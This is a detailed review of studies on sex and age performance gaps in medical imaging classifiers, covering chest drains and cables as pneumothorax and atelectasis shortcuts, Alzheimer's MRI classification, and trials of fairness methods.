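Pneumonia would be a better disease to test, because breast tissue can imitate consolidation in the lower lungs. Haupt, Jolkver and Schwerk (2026), in *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, found a sex gap for pneumonia. They trained Inception-v3 on NIH images with expert-checked pneumonia labels and tested it on 250 diseased and 250 disease-free images of each sex. AUROC was 0.882 for men and 0.837 for women, a difference of 0.045 (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.091). The model produced 73 false alarms for women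 and 55 for men.

Haupt and colleagues also used Grad-CAM, which draws a heatmap of the image regions that contributed most to a score. In men's images, 64.7% of the heat fell inside the lungs, compared with 60.8% in women's. The share was lowest, at 42.0%, in women with false alarms.

This fits the breast hypothesis, but it also fits other explanations. If the lungs fill a smaller part of women's images, less of a blurry heatmap will fall inside them, whichever parts of the image the network uses. Women also made up only 43% of the training data. Haupt and colleagues list breast shadows among several possible causes and say they tested none of them. Cropping or masking the breasts in this dataset would be an obvious next experiment.

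### Does a reversal rule out biology?

Weng and colleagues argue that if biological differences were the main cause, the gap for a given disease should run the same way in every collection. For pneumothorax it does not. But a constant effect of anatomy could still be present underneath a larger difference between the collections, as in these invented figures:

| Contribution to women's AUROC minus men's | NIH | CheXpert |
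|---|---|---|
| Breast tissue | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Differences in patients, labels or images | −0.01 | +0.04 |
| Measured gap | −0.03 | +0.02 |

The reversal shows that anatomy cannot be the whole cause, though it may still contribute. The effect of breast tissue could also vary with the X-ray machine, the exposure and the patients' build.

To find out whether the training data or the test data mattered more, Weng and colleagues took networks trained to detect pneumothorax on one collection, with women making up half the training data, and tested them on the other. Large sex gaps appeared only on NIH test images, whichever collection the network had trained on. The gap can therefore arise without training on NIH data. The cause could be the NIH test labels, or a pattern that networks learn from either collection and that happens to work better for the men in the NIH data.

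They conclude that unknown factors specific to each dataset are the main cause. That seems right for pneumothorax, but the gap may be less robust than it looks. Lotfinia and colleagues tested for chance variation across patients and found no significant sex gap in AUROC on either dataset.

### Chest drains as a sign of pneumothorax

Doctors often treat a pneumothorax by inserting a chest drain, a tube through the chest wall that lets the air out. Many images labeled as pneumothorax therefore show a drain, and a network can learn to detect the tube instead of the faint edge of the collapsed lung. This shortcut is of little use in practice because a patient with a drain already has a diagnosis.

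Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of chest drains in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*. They trained a DenseNet-121 on 24,000 CheXpert images and tested it on 300 images with pneumothorax and 300 without. In the test images, they varied how many of the pneumothorax images showed a drain, and none of the images without pneumothorax showed one.

| Diseased test images with a drain | AUROC on CheXpert | AUROC on NIH |
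|---|---|---|
| All | 0.847 | 0.811 |
| Half | 0.810 | 0.744 |
| None | 0.767 | 0.655 |

Patients with drains might have more obvious disease, so the table alone does not prove that the network was using the drain. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) gives stronger evidence that a network can do this. They trained a DenseNet-121 on CheXpert images chosen so that 75% of those with disease showed a drain and 75% of those without disease did not. On test images where every diseased patient and no disease-free patient had a drain, the AUROC was 0.995. On test images where every disease-free patient and no diseased patient had one, it was 0.226, far worse than guessing.

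### Searching for badly classified clusters

Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, connected drains to the sex gap. They started without a particular suspect and looked for groups of similar images that a pneumothorax network handled badly. They trained the ResNet-50 much as in the 2023 study, with one image per patient and ten splits. The search then had four steps:

1. Take the numbers that the network computes for each image just before its final score. Images that the network treats as similar have similar numbers.
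2. Compress them to 128 numbers with an extra layer, trained on the same task so that it keeps what matters for the diagnosis.
3. Sort the images into clusters with a Gaussian mixture model, which treats each cluster as a bell-shaped cloud of points. Diseased and disease-free images go into separate clusters.
4. Rank the clusters by Brier score, the average squared difference between the network's score and the right answer (1 or 0), allowing for chance in small clusters.

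Olesen and colleagues then compared drains and other illnesses in the best and worst clusters, and found that the proportion of images with drains differed. One sentence in the paper reports this difference in the opposite direction from what a shortcut would produce, but this looks like a slip, because the rest of the analysis fits a shortcut. The network did worst on images showing pneumothorax without a drain or a drain without pneumothorax. In both collections, images with drains got higher scores than images without, for both women and men, whether or not they had the disease.

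The next question was whether one sex had more drains. Existing labels for some of the images gave these rates:

| Images | Men with a drain | Women with a drain |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, pneumothorax | 49.5% | 42.8% |
| CheXpert, pneumothorax | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| CheXpert, no pneumothorax | 23.0% | 14.7% |

A drain raises the model's score, which helps the ranking if the patient has a pneumothorax and harms it otherwise. In the NIH collection, where disease-free images had no drain labels, diseased men are more likely than diseased women to have drains, so the shortcut should favour men. In CheXpert, disease-free men are more likely than disease-free women to have them, so it should favour women. Weng and colleagues had found gaps in these same directions, and a constant effect of breast tissue could not have produced both.

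Olesen and colleagues tested the idea on CheXpert. AUROC differed significantly between the sexes (p < 0.001) when drains were left as they naturally occurred in the labelled images. When they built a test set in which women and men had drains equally often, the difference was no longer significant (p > 0.1). They conclude that reliance on drains causes a large part of the gap reported in earlier work.

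### How large a gap can drains cause?

Suppose disease-free images score 0 on average and diseased images 1, with a standard deviation of 1 in both sexes, and a drain adds 1 to the score. The AUROC then depends on how often each kind of pair occurs. With the CheXpert drain rates:

| Diseased image | Disease-free image | Chance of the right order | Share of men's pairs | Share of women's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
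| drain | no drain | 0.92 | 38.9% | 42.8% |
| drain | drain | 0.76 | 11.6% | 7.4% |
| no drain | no drain | 0.76 | 38.1% | 42.5% |
| no drain | drain | 0.50 | 11.4% | 7.3% |

The AUROC is the average chance of ranking a pair correctly, weighted by how common each kind of pair is. It is 0.79 for men and 0.81 for women, a gap of 0.017. The network recognises pneumothorax equally well in both sexes. The AUROC is lower for men because more of their pairs are ones in which the drain's effect on the score cancels out the effect of the disease.

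For the NIH collection, chest drain rates are available only for diseased images. If no disease-free image has a drain, the AUROC is 0.84 for men and 0.83 for women, a gap of about 0.01 that now favours men. The gap stays close to 0.01 if a fifth of the disease-free images in each sex have drains.

These gaps are small compared with some published ones. Rafferty and Rajan found sex gaps of 0.032 to 0.055. Their gaps on CheXpert favoured men, whereas the drain rates in that dataset favour women. The assumed effect of a drain is also on the large side for an ordinary CheXpert network. The AUROCs of 0.847 and 0.767 that Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues measured correspond to a drain adding about 0.4, which gives a CheXpert gap of only 0.007. At the other extreme, a network that scored every image with a drain above every image without one would have a gap of 0.04.

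The tests by Lotfinia and colleagues would usually not detect a gap of 0.01 or 0.02, so the absence of a sex gap in their results does not conflict with the drain explanation.

The drain explanation is harder to support for the NIH images. The large gaps in the cross-testing appeared only on these images, but Olesen and colleagues could balance drains only on CheXpert, because they had no drain labels for disease-free NIH images. In the example, even a model that relies entirely on drains has an NIH gap of just 0.02 if a fifth of disease-free images in each sex show a drain. Either disease-free men in the NIH collection have fewer drains than disease-free women, or something else adds to the gap.

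### How good are the drain labels?

The CheXpert drain labels cover only 972 images and come largely from Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues. Two data science students with no experience of medical images learned from published guides what drains look like. They labelled images independently, discussed their disagreements and dropped the images they could not agree on. They continued until they had 300 pneumothorax images with drains, and the test sets use another 300 without. The drain rates of about 50% among diseased patients therefore probably reflect how the students collected the images, not how often Stanford patients had drains.

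The difference among disease-free patients, 23.0% against 14.7%, matters more for the argument. If 600 of the 972 images show pneumothorax and the other 370 or so are split equally between women and men, the standard error of this difference is about 4 percentage points, so the difference is only about twice its standard error.

A test set of this size also gives an imprecise AUROC gap, with a standard error of nearly 0.03. Olesen and colleagues' p values are much smaller than that would suggest, probably because they come from comparing ten trained networks, all tested on the same labelled patients. Olesen and colleagues urge caution because two sets of labels for the NIH images give significantly different rates of drains. They also note that other illnesses differed between the best and worst clusters, but did not follow this up.

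In Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues' own test sets, no disease-free patient had a drain, and in two of the three versions either all or none of the diseased patients did. Drain rates in those two versions could not differ by sex, yet AUROC was generally higher for women. With 600 images per test, this could be chance, but if it isn't, something other than drain rates explains some of women's advantage.

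### ECG cables

Olesen and colleagues repeated the search for atelectasis, a partly collapsed lung. Looking through the best and worst clusters, they noticed the cables of heart monitors (ECG cables), and then labelled 100 images from each cluster:

| Images | Best cluster | Worst cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 99% with cables | 50% with cables |
| No atelectasis | 10% with cables | 95% with cables |

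The network seems to use cables as a sign of atelectasis. This is plausible because patients on heart monitors are usually ill enough to be in bed, and atelectasis is common in bedridden patients. But bedside images differ from standard ones in many other ways, and the network may rely on those differences instead. The percentages also come from the clusters at the two extremes, so they exaggerate the difference across the whole collection.

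In their abstract, Olesen and colleagues go further and suggest that the sex gap for atelectasis arises partly because women and men differ in how often they have cables. They do not report cable rates by sex, so this remains a hypothesis.

### Drains, sex and age in newer models

Pretraining on far more images has not removed the drain shortcut. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) tested models pretrained this way on small pneumothoraces, where the disease is hardest to see and a chest tube is easiest to see. Most models did well when the patient had a tube. When the patient had no tube and only a final layer was trained on each model's features, no model did better than guessing. The models were also poor at outlining the pneumothorax, with or without a tube. A model that identifies the disease but can't show where it is is probably detecting the tube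 instead.

Two studies looked at both drains and sex. Sourget and colleagues tested six vision-language models, and five did better on NIH pneumothorax images with drains than on those without. The difference was 0.09 to 0.30 on a precision-based measure adjusted for how rare the disease is. The same models had fairly small sex gaps on MIMIC-CXR. The worked example shows that a model can rely heavily on drains and still have a small sex gap, but these two results don't test the link directly because they come from different hospitals.

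*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* covers both breast tissue and chest drains, using the NIH images. The AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.840 among patients with drains and 0.812 among those without, and there was no notable sex difference. The small difference between the drain groups provides little evidence about the shortcut, because the shortcut affects only pairs in which one patient has a drain and the other does not. In the worked example, AUROC is 0.76 both among images with drains and among images without, even though a drain adds as much to the score as the disease does.

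That study also used software to label drains in the disease-free images. The software marked a drain in 46% of them, at least twice the rate in CheXpert. The researchers examined five images by eye and found drains in three that the software had marked as having none. If the software both misses drains and marks ones that aren't there, it would be hard to repeat the balancing test on NIH images without new labels.

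Women and men in the NIH collection differ in other ways that could affect the gap. Yayan (2026), in *Sex-, Age-, and Projection-Related Variability in Pneumothorax and Pulmonary Mass Detection Frequencies*, found that men had 15% higher odds of a bedside (AP) image, after adjusting for age and for the pneumothorax and lung mass labels. AUROCs on NIH images tend to be slightly lower for that view, so this difference would, if anything, favour women and does not explain why men did better on pneumothorax. Between the ages of 41 and 80, the odds of an image being labelled with pneumothorax were about a third lower for men than for women. This could affect the AUROC if it arose because the women had different underlying illnesses or came back more often for follow-up images after treatment.

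The drain explanation is still untested for age gaps. The first step would be to count how often older and younger patients have drains, which none of these studies reports.

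## Alzheimer's detection from brain MRI in matched men and women

Alzheimer's disease may damage women's and men's brains at different speeds, so an AUROC gap in detecting it could reflect a biological difference, unlike a gap that comes from chest drains. The disease shrinks brain tissue, especially in and around the hippocampus, a structure deep in each temporal lobe that is important for memory. Classifiers use this shrinkage, or atrophy, to detect the disease on MRI scans. In one study, AUROC was much higher for women than for men even though the researchers had balanced the data by sex and age. Other studies of largely the same volunteers found a smaller gap or none.

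### Fifty networks and 432 volunteers

*Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection* (Klingenberg, Stark and colleagues, 2023) started with 573 ADNI volunteers who were healthy or had Alzheimer's. Younger women were overrepresented, so the researchers grouped everyone by diagnosis and five-year age band, then dropped people at random until each band had as many women as men. That left 306 healthy volunteers and 126 with Alzheimer's.

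The researchers put 306 people in the training set and 63 each in the validation and test sets. Each test set had only 18 patients with Alzheimer's, so the results depend heavily on which patients are in it. To account for this, the researchers repeated the balancing and splitting ten times and trained a small convolutional network five times on each split. The table shows averages over the 50 networks.

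| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.950 | 0.862 |
| Sensitivity | 84% | 71% |
| Specificity | 91% | 87% |

The women's ROC curve lies above the men's throughout. A shortage of women in the training data can't explain the gap. The researchers could not test other sex ratios, because accuracy fell sharply when they halved the training set.

They also used three clinical scores to check whether the women were more seriously ill. The sexes did not differ significantly on the Clinical Dementia Rating or the Mini-Mental State Examination in any split. Male and female patients differed weakly on ADAS13 in six of the ten splits, but the men had the worse scores, which should have made them easier to detect.

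Klingenberg and colleagues conclude that severity does not explain the gap. However, the clinical scores measure symptoms, and the network uses only the brain scan. If women have more atrophy than men with the same scores, the women's scans will still be easier to classify.

### Relevance maps

The researchers applied layer-wise relevance propagation to see which parts of the brain the networks used. This method passes the network's score for Alzheimer's backwards through the layers. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that fed it, in proportion to their positive contributions. For example, if a unit has a relevance of 0.8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 0.6 and 0.2. At the end, every point in the scan has a share of the original score.

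In patients with Alzheimer's, most of the relevance was in and around the hippocampus, elsewhere in the temporal lobe, and beside the fluid-filled ventricles, which widen as the brain shrinks. Alzheimer's affects these areas, and the average maps for women and men showed no clear difference. The maps are therefore some evidence against a shortcut outside these areas, but they don't show what the network detects within them.

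Women's maps had more relevance in every region examined, but this mostly reflects the higher scores the networks gave women with Alzheimer's, because the relevance in a map adds up to the score. Relative to its average, relevance also varied more from patient to patient among men, by 10% to 30%. Klingenberg and colleagues suggest that the disease may take more varied forms in men.

The extra variation could also come from the missed cases. Suppose a patient's map has a relevance of 1 if the network detects the disease and 0 if it doesn't. With sensitivities of 84% for women and 71% for men, the standard deviation divided by the mean is 0.44 for women and 0.64 for men. The value for men is 45% higher, even though all the detected patients have identical maps.

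### Biological explanations

Klingenberg and colleagues cite studies in which women with Alzheimer's lost brain tissue faster than men of the same age, both in the hippocampus and overall. They also cite evidence that men are more resilient, with fewer symptoms than women for the same amount of disease. Some men classed as healthy may therefore already have atrophy, which would make them harder to distinguish from men with Alzheimer's.

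The evidence that women are more resilient to Alzheimer's than men is mixed. *Sex differences in Alzheimer's disease* (Massoumzadeh, Powles and colleagues, 2026) reviews 120 imaging studies. Some found that women's verbal memory held up better in the early stages despite deposits of amyloid, one of the two proteins that build up in Alzheimer's. Several others found that, among people with amyloid deposits, women had more of the second protein, tau, especially in the temporal lobe. More than 90% of the studies reported some sex difference, but the reviewers warn that researchers who find none may not publish the comparison.

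Better verbal memory could also delay women's diagnosis, as Neufang, Akhrif and Beyan (2026) argue in *Gender bias in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*. The ADNI data in *Relationship of sex differences in cortical thickness and memory* fit this idea. Women outperformed men on a word-recall test when healthy and when they had mild cognitive impairment, a stage between normal ageing and dementia. In several brain regions, the cortex was about as thick in women with mild cognitive impairment as in healthy women, but much thinner in women with dementia.

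These accounts lead to different expectations about which scans are easy to classify:

| Account | Scans of patients | Scans of healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Women's brains shrink faster | Women's easier | No clear difference |
| Men tolerate more damage before symptoms appear | Men's easier | Men's harder |
| Women's verbal memory hides early disease | Women's easier | Women's harder |

Sensitivity and specificity were both higher for women, and neither resilience account predicts both differences. Faster brain shrinkage in women combined with hidden disease in men classed as healthy would fit, but an explanation chosen after seeing the results has weaker support than one that predicted them.

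### Recruitment and diagnosis

ADNI's participants are volunteers, and women and men may volunteer for different reasons. For example, if healthy men are more likely than healthy women to join because they have noticed memory problems, the healthy male group will contain more early disease, even if Alzheimer's affects both sexes in the same way.

The men's diagnoses may also be less accurate. Men have a higher risk of disease in the brain's blood vessels, which can cause dementia. Klingenberg and colleagues note that some of the men in ADNI may have this kind of dementia, although the study was meant to include only dementia related to Alzheimer's.

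Suppose the true AUROC is 0.95 for both sexes, but a fifth of the men diagnosed with Alzheimer's have another dementia, and the model scores their scans above those of healthy men only half the time. The men's measured AUROC would then be 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86, the figure in the study. A fifth is a lot, but a smaller share of misdiagnosed men could account for part of the gap.

### Head size and image registration

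Men have larger heads than women on average. Before training, Klingenberg and colleagues used software to warp every brain scan to fit a standard template, a step called registration. This removes most differences in overall size, but it may also hide some of the atrophy, perhaps more in one sex than the other. The study used only one registration method, so it can't show whether the performance gap depends on that choice.

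Two studies suggest that researchers should control for head size when comparing women's and men's brain scans, without assuming that it accounts for every difference, though both studies classified sex and did not address Alzheimer's detection. In *Classifying sex with volume-matched brain MRI*, a classifier still identified sex with at least 92% accuracy after women and men were matched by head size. Dibaji, Ospel and colleagues (2024), in *Sex differences in brain MRI using deep learning toward fairer healthcare outcomes*, found that their sex classifier was more biased for very large and very small brains.

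### About nine patients of each sex

Each test set had about nine women and nine men with Alzheimer's. With so few cases, the AUROC difference has a standard error of about 0.10 by Hanley and McNeil's formula, larger than the measured gap of 0.088.

Using ten splits makes the estimate more precise, but the splits reuse the same people. If all 63 patients and 153 healthy volunteers of each sex counted equally in the results, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.037. Ten random draws will miss roughly a fifth of the patients and count others several times, which raises the standard error to about 0.047. The gap is then a little under two standard errors.

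The published p value for the gap between men and women in balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) is 0.0000024. This matches a t-test that treats the 50 networks as 50 independent results, so it mostly reflects variation across training runs and splits rather than across patients. The gap may well be real, but the evidence for it is far weaker than the p value suggests.

### Four measurements against a neural network

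In *Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging* (2022), Petersen, Feragen and colleagues trained models on sets of ADNI brain scans with 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% women, much as Larrazabal and colleagues did with chest X-rays. They kept the number of people and the share with Alzheimer's constant. Their five test sets had no people in common, and each included 25 patients and 25 healthy volunteers of each sex.

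The study compared two kinds of model. One was a convolutional network with 337,000 parameters that took in the whole scan. The other was logistic regression, which used a weighted sum of four numbers: age, the volume inside the skull, and the volumes of the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex.

The simple model had a significantly higher AUROC than the network. The sex ratio of its training data did not significantly affect its AUROC, which was only slightly higher for women than for men. Because this model adjusts for head size and uses the same few measurements for everybody, the result suggests that any small advantage for women comes from the measurements rather than from something specific to neural networks. But the women were about two years younger on average, and the significance test again compared many models on the same test patients.

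The network did not clearly perform better on whichever sex dominated its training data. Having more women in the training data tended to improve results for both sexes, but the only significant improvements were in a second task, predicting which people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's. Having more younger people in the training data tended to improve results for younger people and worsen them for older people, but most of these trends were not significant.

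Petersen and colleagues suggest that women may be diagnosed when the disease is less advanced in the brain, which might make them more useful training examples and also explain the better results for women. It is doubtful that earlier diagnosis explains the better results, since less advanced disease should normally be harder to see.

### Alzheimer's, schizophrenia and autism

Wang, Chaudhari and Davatzikos (2023), in *Bias in machine learning models can be significantly mitigated by careful training*, looked at three disorders. Their Alzheimer's data combined ADNI with collections from Pennsylvania and Australia. They first trained a basic neural network on measurements taken from the MRI scans, with little preparation of the data:

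| Disorder | Overall AUROC | Higher AUROC by sex | Age group with a lower AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's | 0.924 | Women | Over 80 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.806 | Men | Over 35 |
| Autism | 0.572 | Not stated | Under 20 |

The sex gaps are opposite in the two disorders, so a general effect of head size or registration is less likely to be the only cause. Such an effect would be expected to favour the same sex in both. Biology specific to each disorder could explain the opposite gaps, but so could differences in recruitment or diagnosis. Men outnumbered women in the schizophrenia data (63% to 37%), so imbalance may have contributed there. Imbalance fits the age results less well, because none of the three groups with a lower AUROC was the smallest.

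The researchers then prepared the data more carefully, for example by rescaling skewed measurements and filling in missing values, and searched systematically for better training settings. With these changes, the same type of network no longer had a significant sex gap in any of the three disorders. Its AUROC stayed at 0.924 for Alzheimer's but fell to 0.762 for schizophrenia. A combination of several kinds of model did slightly better than the basic network in all three disorders, also without significant sex gaps.

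Wang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that careful training can remove bias, but the evidence for Alzheimer's is weaker than that. The retrained network's sex gap had a p value of 0.086 across five test sets, which corresponds to a difference of about 1.2 standard deviations between the sexes' results. The gap probably shrank, but a test with five results per sex could easily miss a remaining gap. Still, if better preparation of the same data can shrink a gap, biology alone can't have determined its original size.

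### Sex as a shortcut

Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, tested whether a network will use a person's sex to diagnose Alzheimer's. They confirmed that networks can recognise sex from ADNI scans, with F1 scores of 0.87 to 0.93. They then built training sets in which most patients were of one sex and most healthy people of the other, and reversed the pattern in the test set. These networks performed worse than networks whose training and test sets had similar proportions. Accuracy generally rose for the combinations of sex and diagnosis that were common in training and fell for the rare ones, which is consistent with the networks having learned sex as a shortcut.

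The researchers also used heatmaps to rank brain regions by importance. The regions that gained importance in the biased networks tended to be those that mattered for recognising sex, with rank correlations of 0.59 to 0.85. After accounting for the baseline shared by both rankings, the link was significant in only one of the two sex experiments, where it was significant for both types of network.

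This shortcut can't easily explain the gap of 0.088, because in that study each diagnosis had equal numbers of women and men at every age. The shortcut would also mainly shift one sex's scores rather than change the ranking within each sex. The experiment is more relevant to studies that use ADNI without such matching. In Petersen and colleagues' sample, men made up 54% of the patients with Alzheimer's but 44% of the healthy volunteers.

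### Newer results from ADNI

The newest large comparison found no advantage for women. In *A4-MR*, Dsouza, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a foundation model from the MRI scanner maker GE HealthCare. They left the model unchanged and trained a small classifier on its output for the hippocampus and nearby structures, using scans from 339 ADNI volunteers with Alzheimer's and 521 healthy ones. AUROC was 0.870 for women and 0.892 for men, and the difference was not significant when they resampled patients.

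If women and men were divided roughly as in the 2022 study, that difference has a standard error of about 0.026. A true advantage for women of more than 0.03 is therefore unlikely with this model. The researchers did not match the sexes by age, but AUROC hardly varied with age, from 0.888 to 0.899 across three bands. (A shared threshold still treated the ages differently. From under 70 to 70 and over, sensitivity rose from 57% to 83% and the false positive rate from 0% to 17%.)

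Training on one sex brought no advantage for that sex:

| Training data | AUROC for women | AUROC for men |
|---|---|---|
| Women only | 0.828 | 0.853 |
| Men only | 0.848 | 0.859 |
| Everybody | 0.870 | 0.892 |

The foundation model had already learned from scans of both sexes, so the mix in this last step may matter less. Even so, the results in the table match the 2022 finding that the majority sex gains no clear advantage.

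These studies draw on many of the same ADNI volunteers but disagree about the AUROC gap between men and women. This suggests that the size of the gap depends heavily on the model, how the scans were prepared or which volunteers were chosen. If Alzheimer's were much easier to see on MRI in women, a strong classifier should have a higher AUROC for women in every study.

### Evidence from other cohorts

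No study has yet repeated the matched comparison in a large cohort outside ADNI. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) comes closest to ordinary clinical practice, using scans from the NYU Langone hospitals in New York. It reports broadly consistent AUROCs across patient groups, including for dementia, but dementia in hospital patients has many causes besides Alzheimer's.

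Smaller studies tend to favour men, though mostly within the range of chance:

- *Early diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease using machine learning* tested a classifier on 64 women and 63 men from ADNI and another collection, OASIS. It made eight errors for women and four for men, and the difference in performance was not significant.
- *A confounder controlled machine learning approach* used functional MRI, which measures brain activity. Accuracy was higher for men in both Alzheimer's and schizophrenia, but significantly so only in schizophrenia.
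- *Explainable machine learning for predicting longitudinal dementia status* found an AUROC of 0.83 for women and about 0.89 for men, with 15 people of each sex.

*Machine learning for the prediction of amyloid PET positivity using plasma biomarkers* avoids the problem of clinical diagnosis by predicting whether a PET scan will show amyloid in the brain. AUROC was 0.962 for men and 0.847 for women, though the women's result varied widely across the five test sets (standard deviation 0.11). The model relied mainly on blood tests, so the study provides little evidence about MRI, but it does show that a confirmed label doesn't guarantee an advantage for women.

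### Separating biology from recruitment

Testing a cohort that recruited people differently would show whether the gap is particular to ADNI, and large enough cohorts exist. *Advancing fair and explainable machine learning for neuroimaging dementia pattern classification* (Ho, Charisis and colleagues, 2026) compared racial and ethnic groups using data that include 1,842 people with Alzheimer's-type dementia and 4,834 healthy people from outside ADNI. If women make up 62% of both the dementia and healthy groups, as they do in the sample overall, and the AUROC is about 0.9, the standard error of a sex gap would be only about 0.01.

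Measurements of amyloid and tau could then test the competing explanations one at a time:

| Change to the test set | Explanation supported if the gap shrinks |
|---|---|
| Remove patients without amyloid and tau | More of the men had another kind of dementia |
| Remove healthy people who have amyloid or tau | More of the healthy men had hidden disease |
| Match women and men with Alzheimer's by amount of tau | The women's disease was more advanced |

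Autopsy would confirm the diagnoses more reliably, but only for people who have died and whose families agreed to it, which would introduce another selection bias.

The last row doesn't explain why women's disease could be more advanced. Tau may build up faster in women, or good verbal memory may delay their diagnosis. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to follow women and men from before their first symptoms and compare scans taken the same length of time after amyloid first appeared, regardless of their diagnosis at that point.

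## Trials of methods meant to close the gap

Researchers have tried many ways to make a classifier work equally well for women and men, or for younger and older patients. The results are also evidence about what causes the gaps. If training a network on equal numbers of women and men closes its AUROC gap, imbalance was probably part of the cause. If hiding the patient's sex closes it, the network may have been using sex as a shortcut. So far no method has closed AUROC gaps reliably, and two methods that raised AUROC in every age group sometimes widened the gap between the groups.

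### How the methods work

Balanced sampling uses images from the smaller group more often during training, so that each group makes up an equal share, but the repeated images add no new patients.

Worst-group weighting sets training weights by error rather than by group size. One version, GroupDRO, tracks each group's training error and gives more weight to the groups where it is highest. Another, Just Train Twice, doesn't require patients' sex or age. It trains one network as usual, then trains a second with extra weight on the images the first got wrong.

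Adversarial training reduces the information about sex or age in a classifier's internal features. A small second network, the adversary, learns to predict the patient's sex from those features, while the classifier learns both to detect disease and to make the adversary fail. This can remove a shortcut based on sex. But if a disease looks different in old age, removing information about age can also remove useful signs of the disease.

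A generator can produce synthetic X-rays that match a description, such as a 70-year-old woman with pneumonia. These can supplement groups with few real images, but the generator can only reproduce patterns from the real images it was trained on. Adding clinical data means combining the image score with information such as the patient's age and other illnesses. Separate thresholds apply a different cut-off to each group without changing the classifier.

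Using a separate threshold for each group can't change an AUROC gap, because it doesn't change the order of patients' scores. The other methods can change the gap, but only by reordering scores within a group. If adversarial training only removed a constant upward shift in women's scores, error rates would become more equal but both subgroup AUROCs would stay the same.

### Levelling down

It is easy to shrink a gap by levelling down, which means making the better-off group worse off without helping the other group. Suppose the AUROC is 0.90 for men and 0.85 for women, with normally distributed scores and a standard deviation of 1. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.73 to the men's scores lowers their AUROC to 0.85 and closes the gap. At a false positive rate of 20%, the classifier then detects 73% of the men's cases instead of 83%, while the women's results stay the same.

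*OxEnsemble* (2025), which describes a way of combining networks when data are scarce, gives the extreme example of a classifier that always returns the same answer, which is useless even though its sensitivity is equal across patient groups.

A report of a smaller gap therefore means little without the AUROC of each group before and after.

### Nine methods on two chest X-ray collections

The 2022 paper *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* compared ordinary training with nine alternatives on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. Two were balanced sampling and a separate network for each group. Four were designed to equalize sensitivity and false positive rates across groups, and three gave extra weight to groups or images with large errors. All used DenseNet-121 to predict "No Finding", pneumothorax or fracture. For each method, the researchers kept the settings that gave the highest worst-group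 AUROC.

With every method, the AUROC for "No Finding" in MIMIC-CXR remained much lower for older patients. No method significantly outperformed balanced sampling on any measure. Balanced sampling sometimes improved on ordinary training, especially in AUROC, so imbalance may have contributed to the age gap, but most of the gap remained after balancing.

The methods that aimed for equal error rates achieved them, but the models performed worse. Three of these methods add a penalty during training for treating groups differently, and the researchers increased this penalty step by step in a comparison of racial and ethnic groups. At high settings, the differences in sensitivity and false positive rate disappeared, but AUROC fell sharply, the scores became less accurate as probabilities, and no group gained. This was worse than levelling down, because even the group that the method should have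 helped did worse.

Part of the loss follows from the goal of making both error rates equal across groups. If one group's ROC curve lies above the other's, the model has higher sensitivity for that group at any given false positive rate. Equalizing the error rates then requires raising the lower curve or giving up some performance on the higher one, and the penalty does not raise the lower curve.

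Labelling errors may be another cause of the age gap. Among the relabelled "No Finding" reports from the same study, the software's label was right for only 64%. Label accuracy did not differ significantly between women and men, but it did differ by age, and was highest for patients aged 18 to 40 and lowest for those over 80. AUROC followed the same pattern.

If 70% of these labels were right for younger patients and 50% for older ones, then by the earlier calculation for label errors, a model with a true AUROC of 0.90 at every age would have measured values of 0.78 and 0.70. No change in training could close that gap, because the errors are in the test data. The evidence isn't conclusive, because older patients' other illnesses make their reports harder to label, even for a radiologist, and may make their images harder to read.

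### Fair at one hospital, less so at the next

In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023; journal version 2024) trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR with six methods, including balanced sampling, GroupDRO and adversarial training. They measured the gap between patient groups in how often the networks missed disease. For the "No Finding" label, they measured the gap in the false positive rate, which is the share of sick patients whom the network called healthy.

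With ordinary training, the share of cardiomegaly cases missed differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. GroupDRO and adversarial training could close this gap at a similar overall AUROC. This result looks more hopeful than the one from 2022, probably because the goal was easier. Shifting one group's scores or giving it a separate threshold can equalise missed disease, so the result is little evidence about AUROC gaps. For "No Finding", networks with smaller error gaps between age groups also tended to have larger calibration gaps between them (correlation −0.85), and the same was true for sex (−0.73).

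The MIMIC-CXR test set has 8,063 images of patients aged 80 or over and 7,319 of patients aged 18 to 40. Older patients are not scarce in this collection, so a shortage of them is unlikely to explain the low AUROC found for them in 2022.

Yang and colleagues then tested the networks on images from other hospitals. Networks with a higher AUROC on MIMIC-CXR also tended to have a higher AUROC on these images, but networks with smaller gaps on MIMIC-CXR did not consistently have smaller gaps elsewhere. Across 16 combinations of label and patient grouping, smaller gaps on MIMIC-CXR were clearly associated with smaller gaps elsewhere in eight and with larger gaps in five. The association was weak in the other three.

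For example, one network was trained on CheXpert to predict "No Finding", and its false positive rate there was almost the same for women and men. On MIMIC-CXR the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. As with the pneumothorax gap, a fixed biological difference can't be the whole cause.

On average, gaps at new hospitals were smallest with adversarial training and with networks whose features contained the least information about the patient's group. Yang and colleagues report a p value of about 10<sup>−117</sup> for the advantage of adversarial training over ordinary training. A comparison across 42 settings can't produce a p value that small, so the test probably counted repeated bootstrap draws as separate results. The advantage may be real, but its size matters more than the p value.

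### Hiding age and sex in newer trials

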